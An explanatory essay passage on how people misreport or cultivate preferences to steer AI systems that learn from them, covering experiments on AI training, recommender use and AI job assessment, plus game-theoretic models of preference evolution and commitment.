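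Some leading laboratories now train models on written principles as well as ratings. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model uses such principles to criticise and revise its own answers, then trains on the revisions. OpenAI has trained models to recall written safety policies and reason about them before answering. Human trainers still supply data, as they did for GPT-5.6. Laboratories have therefore adopted part of the proposal, but mostly with principles they wrote themselves. A variant called collective constitutional AI takes its principles from members of the public.

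### When a need looks like a strong wish

Suppose Chloe's poor circulation makes her hands go numb below 25 degrees. She asks for a warm house as insistently as Ana asks for a cold one. An assistant that ignored strength of preference and gave them equal budgets would treat them alike, although Chloe has a medical need and Ana doesn't.

Scanlon would answer that numb hands give Chloe a claim however she feels about them. But the assistant must then be able to tell what counts as a need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a common approach, which gives special weight to things people must have to avoid harm. An arsonist's need for a match to start a fire gives nobody a reason to provide one. The boundary between needs and wants is hard to fix, because people now see central heating and internet access as needs but used to see them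 as wants.

People can also create needs on purpose. If the assistant responds to need, Ben could give away all his jumpers and then really need a warm house. Checking for this would mean investigating how his need arose, which is what supporters of the third view do with preferences. But the assistant could often avoid the investigation by meeting the need in the way that burdens the others least. If it offers Ben a jumper instead of heating the house to 25 degrees, he doesn't get the warm house he wanted.

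The view also raises a worry about paternalism. The philosopher James Griffin imagines scholars who would rather have a bigger library than exercise equipment that would improve their health. It would be odd to insist on the equipment because health is a need. A supporter of urgency can reply that need determines how much others owe the scholars, not how they must spend it. *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* (2017) similarly says that a public standard of welfare should, as far as is reasonable, give each person's aims the relative importance that person gives them. Equal budgets do this, since they let Ann show that she cares more about mountains than trains without anyone having to compare her feelings with Bob's.

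### Bad luck

Equal budgets can be unfair to people with disabilities. A blind castaway with 100 shells may have to spend most of them on help that the others don't need. Dworkin's remedy is to ask what insurance people would have bought if they had known their ambitions but not whether they would be disabled.

Suppose ten of 1,000 islanders will go blind, and nobody knows who. If each would pay 2 shells for insurance, the total is 2,000 shells, or 200 for each person who goes blind. The state can collect the premiums as taxes and pay out as though everyone had bought the policy, which also limits what the others must pay. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, by Williams and Otsuka, Williams argues that hypothetical insurance may show how much redress justice requires without imposing unreasonable costs on better-off people.

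Louis can't use this scheme to fund his claret, because he knows his tastes when he buys the insurance. But that result depends on what Dworkin lets people know when they insure. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* points out that Dworkin has to justify insuring people against blindness but not against expensive tastes. Payouts may also fail the envy test. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* observes that a person who can't work may get a generous sum and still envy people who can, because work brings social and psychological benefits as well as money.

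The housemates could use the same idea. If none of them knew who would have poor circulation, they might agree that anyone who had it could keep the shared rooms at 25 or above. Chloe would get what she needs without having to seem more upset than Ana, though she would probably have to prove her condition.

### Who writes the rules

When strong preferences no longer give people leverage, the best way to gain an advantage is to influence the rules. Ana could propose that the house never go above 22 degrees, to save energy. She wouldn't need to lie, since this really would save energy. Requiring reasons that others can accept wouldn't stop her, because she would look for an acceptable reason to keep the house cool.

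Ann can turn equal budgets to her advantage by controlling the list of questions. Before she and Bob mark what matters most, she adds a third question: whether to bring her parrot, which screams all night. She doesn't care about the answer, but Bob can't bear to have the parrot along, so he has to use his only mark to stop it. A coin toss now decides between train and plane. Ann can expect 2.5 instead of 2 from the destination and transport, and Bob can expect only 1 instead of 2. A fixed list would prevent Ann from adding questions, but whoever draws it up could gain the same advantage.

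Manipulating the rules is at least easier to notice than taking cold showers in secret, because Ben and Chloe can read Ana's proposal and object to it. But it also matters more, since a single clause in a chatbot's written principles can affect millions of people, while one dishonest labeler usually changes very little. Well-organised groups are likely to have the most say. Li warns that good participation depends on social infrastructure that some communities lack, so asking everyone to help write the norms could make existing inequalities worse. Leaving the job to developers isn't neutral either. Li cites a study of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States whose members discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own.

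## Do people distort what they show to AI systems?

Most of the examples so far of people gaming a thermostat or a travel assistant are hypothetical. If real people seldom act like Ana, it hardly matters which of the five views is right. Researchers have begun to test whether people do act this way, usually by telling some participants that an AI will learn from their choices or judge their answers, and comparing them with participants who aren't told this.

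People change their behaviour in nearly all of these experiments. Explaining why is harder, because a false report can have several causes. Ana likes 23 degrees but says 21 to pull the average towards her ideal. Ben likes 25, but he might say 22 because he thinks an assistant ought to learn to save energy, even if that leaves him chilly. Chloe likes 26, but she might say 30 to raise the average, not knowing that the landlord has switched the thermostat to the median. Ana acts from self-interest and Ben follows a norm. Chloe also acts from self-interest, but she is wrong about how the system works.

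A designer would need to treat Ana, Ben and Chloe differently. Replacing the average with the median removes Ana's reason to lie, but Ben would still say 22, since he never expected to gain anything. The new rule works for Chloe only after someone explains it to her.

### Paying to teach an AI fairness

The most direct evidence comes from a group at Washington University in St. Louis that uses the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total.

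In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) gave 213 people 24 offers each, ranging from $1 to $6 out of $10. Half the offers were presented as coming from an AI and half as coming from another person. About half the participants read that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did. The reported test statistics imply a modest gap of roughly 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups treated offers of $4 or more alike.

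This could be ordinary self-interest. The later session paid a bonus three times as large, so it made sense to give up a little money early if that taught the AI to offer more. Kool gave this explanation to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, and added that it was "not super surprising".

The second experiment tested that explanation. The researchers recruited 339 people and told some of them that they would never play against the AI they were training, but that other participants would. These people also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.7 standard deviations. People who expected to play against the AI themselves exceeded the control group by about 0.6, and the difference between the two training groups was well within what chance could produce. According to TRIADS, the results were similar when participants were told that nobody in the study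 would play against the AI.

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports the same shift across five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. The researchers then invited people to play again and told them no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had trained an AI before kept up their changed behaviour, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a habit. This leaves open whether what they wanted had changed too.

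If people behave the same way whether or not they will benefit, self-interest can't fully explain their behavior. But the experiments don't show that people will make large sacrifices for fairness. In the 2023 experiments, the first session's bonus was 5% of the earnings from one round, which the computer drew at random from 24. Turning down $3 therefore cost 15 cents if the computer drew that round, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted more unfair offers as the stakes rose.

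The training groups, but not the control group, also saw a picture of a webcam in every round to remind them that an AI was learning from them. Some participants may have followed fairness norms more closely because they felt watched. The researchers didn't ask participants why they acted as they did, and Kool told WashU that they might not have been thinking about future consequences at all. The experiment might just have brought out their natural tendency to reject offers that seemed unfair.

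### When fairness costs the trainer money

In those experiments, self-interest and fairness both favoured rejecting low offers. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) separated the two motives by changing the AI's role. Participants still decided whether to accept offers, but their decisions now trained an AI to respond to proposals that they or other people would make later.

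Suppose you will later propose splits of $10 to this AI. You can keep $9 if it has learned to accept $1, but only $6 if it has learned to reject anything below $4. Accepting low offers during training therefore earns you money immediately and lets you keep more later. Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on calculation when they train AI.

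This finding fits poorly with the theory behind strategyproof rules, which assumes that people distort their reports when doing so benefits them. These participants gave up money and probably made their own later bargaining harder. Some may have misjudged their own interests because they hadn't worked out what the AI would learn. Others may have understood this and thought an AI should stand up for itself.

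It is also debatable whether Ben and the fair-minded participants are distorting anything. Treiman and colleagues treat their results as a problem for any AI meant to learn unbiased representations of human preferences, and they are right if the aim is to predict what people will accept when no AI is learning. A negotiating assistant trained on this data would predict more rejections of low offers than usually occur. But someone who rejects $2 to teach an AI fairness is also showing how they think an AI should behave. Labelers do much the same when they judge whether a chatbot's answer is helpful instead of whether they like it. If developers want to learn norms, these responses may be better evidence than everyday behaviour.

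The effect may also depend on people paying attention. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read how future participants would be affected. Most agreed to contribute, and most didn't read the details. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, long and short explanations led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

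The readers in the first experiment chose to read, so they may have been stricter about fairness from the start. Still, the result suggests that ordinary users and paid labelers could differ a great deal, since someone who clicks through a chatbot's terms of service may contribute training data without thinking about it, while a labeler can hardly forget what the ratings are for.

### Changes that are not aimed at the training

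People may also treat AI differently without trying to teach it anything. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three. Each group had 12 points to divide, and any two members could agree on a split. The researchers presented some players to the others as AI, although everyone was human. In groups with both labels, the supposed AIs earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI".

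Those players weren't training an AI, so a gap like this can't be an attempt to steer one. People may feel they owe a machine less, or expect it to settle for less. They may also be more willing to lie to one. Treiman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Cohn and colleagues, in which people were more likely to cheat on a coin-tossing task when reporting the result to a machine instead of a person. To find out whether people are trying to influence what a system learns, researchers need to compare people who face the same partner but have different beliefs about whether it is learning. The ultimatum experiments made this comparison, and their participants responded about equally to offers from AI and from people.

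People might also teach an AI things other than fairness. Treiman told WashU that "other people might have different agendas". Some might teach it to favour their own party or religion, which would be closer to the problem the mechanism designers have in mind. Two camps that did this to a shared model would pull it in opposite directions, much as Ann and Bob do when they exaggerate. But a partisan who gains nothing personally is acting out of loyalty and might accept a loss to help the group, so a rule that only ensures that nobody gains personally by lying would not deter them.

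### Listeners who train their feeds

People have an obvious personal incentive to influence what a recommendation algorithm learns. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it. They told half of the recruits that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the rest that the study was about what music people in general like.

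Everyone first had a five-minute warm-up. Before a second session, one group read that the algorithm would now give more weight to their likes and dislikes, another read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and a third got no new information. The player actually chose songs at random for everybody, so differences in recommendation quality can't explain differences in behavior between the groups.

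People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes in the second session than people who didn't. They also skipped 3 more songs within the first five seconds and spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. People who thought the algorithm tracked their likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times among those who thought it tracked their listening time.

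Participants sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants, so telling them that likes matter might prompt them to press the button. Cen and colleagues respond that people who read about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who got no new information, although neither group's instructions mentioned the buttons. This suggests that people already assumed music services learn from likes, and used the buttons less when they thought this service had a better source of information.

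Neither result shows that anyone lied. Someone who skips quickly through songs and rates every one honestly gives the algorithm more information. The researchers counted likes and dislikes together, so the totals don't show whether people clicked "like" on songs they hated. The experiment also found no clear evidence that information about the algorithm had more effect on people who expected recommendations. If people were calculating what would serve them best, learning that likes mattered should have affected this group most, because they had something to gain. Some of the people who didn't expect recommendations may just have been trying to help the researchers.

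The follow-up survey gives better evidence of misreporting. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others said they avoided liking songs they enjoyed, because they might only care for one track by an artist and didn't want a feed full of the rest. One person deliberately rated things the opposite of how they felt, to stay unpredictable. These are all exaggerations in the sense used for Ana.

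About 47% of participants described clearly strategic behaviour on the services they normally use, but this figure is uncertain. The question included examples of talking to an algorithm or hiding things from it, which may have encouraged people to say yes. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share classified as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions. The participants also weren't a representative sample of the public.

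When they expected recommendations, frequent users of music services gave 4.7 extra likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 among people who rarely used such services. This fits self-interest, since frequent users had more to gain from good recommendations, but they may also have been more familiar with the buttons. Participants over 35 also adapted their behavior.

Cen and colleagues also describe a 2023 model by Haupt and colleagues, in which users exaggerate how much they differ from other groups. A jazz fan who also enjoys pop might skip every pop song so that the service doesn't group them with the majority. Haupt and colleagues conclude that this affects minorities in particular. Like Omar in Shirali's model, the jazz fan misleads the system about one preference so that it will serve their other preferences better.

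Most of these listeners therefore want the algorithm to learn their tastes. Their false reports can still mislead it, because a thumbs-up for a hated song looks the same as a sincere one. Cen and colleagues point out that likes might rise under a worse algorithm if users are clicking more to correct it. The listeners aren't trying to take anything from other people, so although their behavior shows that many ordinary users understand how to steer a system, it doesn't show that they would do so against a housemate.

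### Applicants who guess what a machine wants

Applicants have a stronger reason to misrepresent themselves when an AI decides who gets a job. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found, across twelve studies with 13,342 people in total, that people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them.

The field evidence is weak on its own. In a survey of 1,421 job applicants, those who suspected that an algorithm was more involved also reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12. The researchers then advertised two versions of an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork. Freelancers told that an AI would assess them rated themselves 4.4 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 4.0 for those expecting a human. The difference was 0.25 standard deviations among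 278 applicants, and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment.

Controlled experiments gave similar results. Among 513 people who imagined applying to a college, the gap was 0.44 standard deviations. In a sample of 1,166 people from a pool representative of the United States, it was 0.30. One experiment also included people who described themselves without an assessor. They rated themselves 5.4 out of 7 on average for being analytical, compared with 5.6 for people facing a human assessor and 5.9 for people facing an AI. People therefore try to look better for human assessors too, but on this trait their self-descriptions shifted more for the AI.

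Changes this small can still affect who gets chosen. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of the participants in that experiment would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment. They hadn't become more analytical between the two sessions, which were only a few days apart.

The best evidence about motive comes from experiments in which people ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. A good result could get them into a research pool. The table gives the median sum of the analytical qualities' ranks in three such experiments, each with more than 2,300 people. The sum ranges from 10, if all four are ranked at the top, to 26, if all four are at the bottom, so a lower sum means people described themselves as more analytical.

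| Third group in the experiment | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assessor, after asking themselves how their expectations of it might be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| AI assessor, after writing down why it might focus on emotion and intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| AI assessor first, with a human making the final decision | 20 | 18 | 19 |

When people doubted that the AI preferred analytical candidates, they stopped presenting themselves as analytical. When they had just argued that it might value intuition, they presented themselves as slightly more intuitive than people facing a human did. People seem to have adjusted their answers to what they thought would impress the assessor. The pattern is hard to explain by a general unease about machines or a norm that one should be logical with computers.

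People who do this are acting in their own interest, but they are guessing at what the system rewards. Goergen and colleagues warn that the guess may be wrong, because AI systems are getting better at detecting and interpreting emotion. An applicant for a counselling job might hide the warmth the system would have rewarded. People exaggerate what they think will help them, so an employer can't correct for the distortion just by assuming that they exaggerate what actually helps. The distortion may also change when companies change the system or newspapers describe it differently.

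In a job assessment, the employer wants to know what applicants are like, and applicants want the job whatever the answer is. Value learning differs because the system is designed to give people what they say they want, so someone who misjudges how to influence it may be stuck with a result they dislike. Ana would soon notice if her attempt to cool the house had warmed it, whereas a rejected applicant may never find out why.

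### Exaggerating when honesty would pay

Bargaining is closer to the conflict between Ana and her housemates. In *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills* (Stevens, Daamen and colleagues, 2018), 21 people negotiated with two software agents over how to split nine points. In each round, a player had a minimum share of between 1 and 4 points, and lost points if they accepted less. Both sides had to declare their minimum before bargaining, but could lie about it.

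People overstated their minimum by about 1.2 points. Their true minimum averaged 2.75 across the rounds, so they claimed to need over 40% more than they did. Ann used the same tactic when she claimed to have a solo walking holiday lined up.

Exaggerating was a bad tactic against the fair agent. It offered honest players an even split of the gains, but it compared each player's declared minimums with its own over time and became less generous if the player's were suspiciously high. The unfair agent demanded a lot however honest the player was. A player who understood this difference would have told the fair agent the truth, but people exaggerated by 1.17 points with the fair agent and 1.24 with the unfair one. They did not become more honest over 72 rounds. Players reached agreement in 60% of rounds with the fair agent and 75% with the unfair one, though that difference could be due to chance.

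The sample was tiny and consisted mainly of students, so it is weak evidence of how common such exaggeration is. But it shows how people can carry a habit from ordinary haggling over to a system where it leads to worse results. The players were probably acting selfishly, but they were wrong about what would work with the fair agent.

Larger studies of matching systems show that people can misreport their preferences even when a rule is strategyproof. These systems assign applicants to university places or hospital jobs according to ranked lists, and under the usual rule an applicant can't get a better place by submitting a false order. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer studied a system for graduate psychology courses in Israel, in which people could rank the same course with and without a scholarship. Applicants often indicated that they preferred the course without the scholarship, although the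 money came with no conditions. Weaker applicants did so more often, perhaps because they thought it was pointless to ask for funding they were unlikely to win, even though asking could not have hurt their chances of admission.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested 1,714 medical students who had just applied for hospital posts through a system designed to make honesty safe. In a similar task with money at stake, 23% of the students misstated their preferences. If well-educated people with recent experience of such a system still try to outwit it, developers who introduce a strategyproof method for labelers shouldn't expect every answer to be honest. Such mistakes are also systematic. People who expect rejection understate their interest in the options they most want, so a system that learned from their lists would infer that weaker applicants care less about scholarships than stronger applicants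 do.

### What is missing about labelers

There seems to be no published evidence that labelers have distorted their ratings to gain influence over a commercial model. Such evidence would most directly support the worry behind strategyproof RLHF, and the experiments on fairness, music and job applications are at best indirect substitutes for it. In theory, people benefit from exaggerating their preferences when others are training the same AI toward opposing ones, but participants in the ultimatum and music experiments had no reason to think anyone was doing so.

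Labelers may have little reason to distort their ratings for personal gain. If a thousand people contribute equally to an average, a change in one person's rating moves the average by only a thousandth of that change. Many labelers are paid for the work and may never use the product, and one whose ratings look odd might lose the job. Self-interested distortion is therefore less likely among labelers than among three people sharing a thermostat. Labelers may still use their ratings to promote a norm. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot should never flatter people may mark down every flattering answer without expecting any benefit.

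People have deliberately manipulated commercial systems. The Twitter users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay seem to have done it as a prank. Delivery drivers who refused low-paying orders wanted leverage, but over a pricing algorithm. Both groups acted in public and in large numbers. A single labeler who quietly overstates a preference would be much harder to catch, since the ratings would look like those of someone with strong opinions. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that labelers don't do this.

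People can also influence a model by withholding their data. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, examine how contributors to the photo site Unsplash responded when their pictures became training data for commercial AI. They point out that creators can limit access to existing work, change what they make next or stop making anything. If a photographer leaves, the model will learn from whoever remains, and studies that look only for lies would miss this effect.

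A better test of labelers would put their interests in conflict. Researchers could recruit people who disagree about how a chatbot should behave and record their preferences privately, with nothing at stake. They could then ask the same people to rate answers for a model that the whole group would have to use for a month, telling half of them that the developers average the ratings and the other half that the developers take the median. Participants who exaggerated only under the average would be acting like Ana. Those who gave the same altered ratings under both rules might be following a norm, or might not have understood or believed what they were told. A few questions about how the rule works would help tell these explanations apart.

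## Do people come to hold preferences because they pay?

Ana took an autumn to come to prefer 21 degrees, though she could have claimed to prefer it immediately. If hardly anyone changes their tastes for advantage, a system that catches lies solves most of the problem. If people commonly come to want things because wanting them benefits them, catching lies achieves much less, and the third view's plan to discount preferences acquired for advantage would affect many more people than the few who take cold showers.

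The benefits of holding a preference can explain why people hold it in two ways. Someone may change what they want because of what they expect to gain, as Ana did. Or people who happen to have a preference may do well, and others may inherit or copy it, so that it spreads without anyone intending it. Tastes can also drift for reasons unrelated to any benefit, so evidence that preferences change doesn't by itself show that they change for advantage.

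### A temper that earns money

Economists use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992, to study how profitable preferences spread. Players choose whatever suits their preferences best, but their material payoffs, such as money or food, determine how common people like them become. A preference can therefore spread even if acting on it costs money, provided that it improves how other people treat those who hold it.

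The ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, shows how a preference can earn someone money. Suppose proposers offer shares of $10 in whole dollars and care only about money. Ed accepts any offer above zero. For Tess, accepting less than $4 feels like losing $5, so taking $3 is worth −2 to her and she would rather refuse. A proposer who knows their preferences offers Ed $1 and Tess $4. Tess earns $3 more than Ed without ever having to refuse an offer.

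Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed that such advantages are very common. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2004), in *What to Maximize if You Must*, studied games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see each other's preferences. In almost every such game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion raises that player's material payoff. If $\tau$ is the amount, the gain from a small distortion is roughly

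$$c\tau - a\tau^2$$

The first term comes from other people's reactions. The second is the player's loss from their own misjudged actions, which is tiny when the distortion is small because someone who is already doing the best thing loses almost nothing by doing something slightly different. For the same reason, Ana hardly minded the first half-degree when she faked her bedroom temperature. If $c$ is 0.5 and $a$ is 1, a distortion of 0.1 gains the player 0.04. If $c$ is negative, the opposite distortion benefits the player, so the preference that helps may be generous in one game and spiteful in another.

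### When nobody can see it

Tess's advantage depends on the proposer knowing about her temper. Suppose proposers know only what share of responders are like her. Offering $4 always earns the proposer $6. Offering $1 earns $9 from someone like Ed and nothing from someone like Tess, so the $1 offer is better when fewer than a third of responders are like Tess.

| What the responder earns | Proposer sees the preference | Hidden, under a third are tough | Hidden, over a third are tough |
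|---|---|---|---|
| Ed, who accepts anything | $1 | $1 | $4 |
| Tess, who refuses less than $4 | $4 | $0 | $4 |

When tough responders are rare, they do worse than everyone else and become rarer. When they are common, Ed gets the same $4 as Tess without having to refuse an offer. If a careless proposer sometimes offers $1, Ed takes it and Tess doesn't, so he does slightly better.

The general results support the same conclusion. Wang and Wu (2026), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, summarise a 2007 paper by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, who assumed that people meet in random pairs. They found that only behaviour that gives the pair the highest total payoff can survive when preferences are fully visible, but that self-interested behaviour does well when preferences are completely hidden.

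One exception concerns small groups. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) models a group in which everyone plays everyone else twice, once as proposer and once as responder. The proposer can offer either half the money or the smallest possible amount. Suppose five people play for $10, and the smallest possible offer is $1. One of them is vengeful and refuses $1, but nobody knows who. The other four are easygoing and accept it, and everyone offers $1.

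The vengeful player makes four proposals, which the others all accept, and earns $36. Each easygoing player has three proposals accepted, for $27, and takes $1 from each of four greedy proposers, for a total of $31. The vengeful player earns more because everyone else has to face a vengeful responder. With these amounts, a lone vengeful player earns more than the others in any group of fewer than ten people. In a group of 20, the vengeful player would earn $171 and the others $181.

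But the vengeful player in the group of five would have earned $40 by accepting everything, which is $4 more than they got by being vengeful. Their vengefulness also cost each of the others $9. Vengefulness spreads because evolution depends on who does better than their neighbours, but someone choosing a temperament to make money wouldn't choose it. So a preference can be common because it succeeded in the past and still be a bad one to cultivate.

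Repeated dealings can also help when preferences are hidden. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of players who gradually adjusted their strategies. In one game, a player could give up 1 point to give the other 2. When both players adopted only changes that raised their own payoff, about 6% of pairs ended up helping each other. Most pairs did so when one player instead aimed for equal payoffs and then, once payoffs were close, for a high total. The selfish partner didn't have to know what the other player wanted, because it could learn from experience that helping was worthwhile. When players could also change their aims, selfish learning was unstable in many games if aims changed slowly, but did well if aims changed as fast as strategies.

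Wang and Wu find another exception when people choose their partners. They describe people who get satisfaction only from dealing with their own kind, and who try to maximise the pair's total payoff when they do. Even if nobody can see preferences directly, such people leave unsatisfactory partners and pair up with each other, and on average they earn at least as much as any competing type.

### Better readers and better actors

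If people benefit from looking tough, they have a reason to look tough even when they aren't. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, point out that earlier models fixed in advance how well people could see each other's preferences, although people's abilities to conceal and detect preferences should evolve too. In their model, each person has a set of preferences and a level of cunning. Greater cunning takes more resources, but it gives a person some chance of fooling anyone less cunning about what they want and what they will do. When no deception occurs, the two people see each other's preferences.

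Heller and Mohlin's first main result is that in almost all games, a population can be stable only if every pair gets the highest total payoff available. If people have some way to punish each other, this outcome is stable when what a person could gain by departing from it is smaller than what they call the effective cost of deception. To find this cost, they divide the cost of each level of cunning by its chance of fooling the least cunning people, and take the lowest result.

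Suppose two people get 3 points each if they cooperate, and someone who cheats a cooperator gets 5, a gain of 2. If each attempt at cunning uses up 1 point and works 40% of the time, each successful deception takes 2.5 points on average. That is more than the gain, so cooperation is stable. If cunning works 80% of the time, each success takes only 1.25 points, and cheats can invade.

None of these models includes an AI system that learns preferences, but we can infer from them how one might affect the payoffs. Suppose an AI agent makes offers for a proposer. It identifies the responder's preference with probability $p$, and otherwise learns nothing and offers $1, because few responders are tough. Ed earns $1 either way. Tess earns $4 when the agent recognises her and nothing when it doesn't, an average of $4p$ dollars, so her genuinely tough preference earns her more as the agent gets better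 at identifying preferences. She averages more than Ed if the agent recognises her more than a quarter of the time, and at 90% she averages $3.60.

The agent's accuracy also stops Ed from gaining by pretending. Improving an agent's ability to detect lies may therefore reduce exaggeration but give people a stronger reason to develop the preferences they used to fake. As the holiday example showed, a cultivated preference can lead to the same outcome as a false report.

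This inference applies only if the agent gives tough people more. An agent that always offered $5 would give Tess no advantage over Ed, however well it understood them. Preferences also take time to spread. Huck and Oechssler describe the evolution of preferences as a very long process, which can include children learning from parents and peers. AI agents haven't existed long enough to affect what people inherit genetically, but people could copy a successful negotiator's attitude much faster.

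The kind of information the system has may also matter. Dekel and colleagues found that even a small chance of learning someone's preferences exactly could destabilise outcomes that are otherwise stable because each player would lose by changing their action alone. In *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, Pardo (2017) proves that these outcomes remain stable if people get only an almost uninformative signal, however often they get it. An assistant that occasionally reads a user's private diary might therefore have a greater effect on which preferences benefit the people who hold them than an assistant that always has a vague impression of every user.

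### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in the late 1980s that emotions can work as commitments. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating will keep a promise even when cheating would benefit them, and someone with a strong desire for revenge will punish a cheat even when it's too late to recover anything. If other people can recognize these dispositions, they have reason to trust the first person and avoid provoking the second. Such a commitment can be harder to cancel than a contract. Schelling's house seller could pay the buyer's friend to call off the bet, but Tess's temper doesn't depend on a third party who could be paid to cancel it.

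Frank recognised that people would imitate the outward signs of emotion. Heller and Mohlin quote a later warning by the economists Robson and Samuelson that both a flash of the eyes and its link to real anger evolved. A theory built on the assumption that signals are honest therefore leaves out part of the problem.

Winter, Garcia-Jurado and Mendez-Naya (2012), in *Mental Equilibrium and Rational Emotions*, turned the idea into a formal definition. Give each player an emotional state, represented by a utility function that may differ from their material interests. An outcome is a mental equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

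- Given their emotions, no player wants to change their action.
- No player could get a higher material payoff by having different emotions, given everyone else's.

Suppose two people get 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two selfish people would both defect. Now suppose that both hate unequal results, and each values them at −1 even when ahead. If one cooperates, the other wants to cooperate too. If one became selfish and defected, the other would also defect, so the selfish person would get 1 instead of 4. Mutual cooperation is therefore a mental equilibrium. Unconditional kindness would not support it, because a selfish person could get 5 by defecting against a partner who kept cooperating.

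Winter and colleagues suggest that such emotions may have evolved, but that people may also produce them when they are useful. They imagine a traveller whose flight is cancelled. If the other passengers go home quietly, the traveller probably will too. But if an acquaintance has just got a seat on another flight by being very assertive, the traveller is likely to become angry on reaching the desk, and the anger will be real. Winter and colleagues also cite their own 2010 experiment, in which people's emotional reactions to how someone else had divided money depended strongly on whether they had an incentive to react. This is evidence that such emotions serve a purpose, though the traveller's anger may be gone by boarding time.

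The definition has a weakness as an explanation of real preferences. If players' emotions are unrestricted, every division of the money in the ultimatum game can be an equilibrium of this kind. Winter and colleagues therefore restrict the emotions to a dislike of inequality. They also assume that players know each other's emotional states, and argue that long face-to-face dealings make faking harder. There is no such contact when people give a rating from 1 to 7 on a form.

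People can also gain by refusing to make distinctions. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) describes a car buyer who wants to pay about $16,000 and tries to see $20,000 and $22,000 as equally bad. A dealer who believes this has no reason to lower the price only to $20,000. Words such as "unacceptable" help people group options this way and tell others about the grouping.

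Ann could do the same with the holiday. If she came to regard Madeira, the beach and staying at home as equally unacceptable, her scores would be 1 for the Alps and 0 for everything else. Adding Bob's scores gives the Alps 1.4, the beach 1 and Madeira 0.8, so she would get the Alps. If an assistant offered only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down, it would be hard to tell whether Ann really felt this way or was choosing the button closest to her view.

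Lumping outcomes together can also work as a promise to cooperate. Suppose two people each get 10 from cooperating, and cheating a cooperator would bring 11. If both treat anything from 10 upwards as good enough, neither has a reason to cheat. Halpern, Heller and Winter prove that in a broad class of games, when both players use coarse categories, each treats the other better than would best serve their own finer preferences. When only one player uses them, the categories can instead work as a threat. These results require each player to have a good chance of noticing when the other changes categories. If that chance is close to zero, the only possible outcomes are the usual ones of self-interested play.

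### An AI that keeps its user's promises

A person who can't show that they have a conscience might use a machine that visibly has to behave as if they did. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) models this. In the model, some people are conditional cooperators, who enjoy cooperating if the other person does too, and the rest are selfish. Nobody can see which type another person is. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate on their behalf, or an unconstrained one, and sees the other's choice before acting.

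In Ao and Wu's illustration, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators get 3 extra units of satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Without AI, they can cooperate only if they make up at least half the population, because otherwise the risk of meeting a defector is too high. Moral AI lowers that threshold to just above a sixth. Someone who chooses moral AI no longer has to prove their good intentions, and other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating.

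Selfish people can also see this commitment and exploit it. If a third of the population are conditional cooperators, 60% of them use moral AI in equilibrium. Selfish people then earn 1.8 on average and conditional cooperators 1.16. Both earn more than the 1 that everyone would earn without moral AI, but selfish people earn more than conditional cooperators, so their share of the population grows until only a sixth of people are conditional cooperators. At that point, nobody wants moral AI any more.

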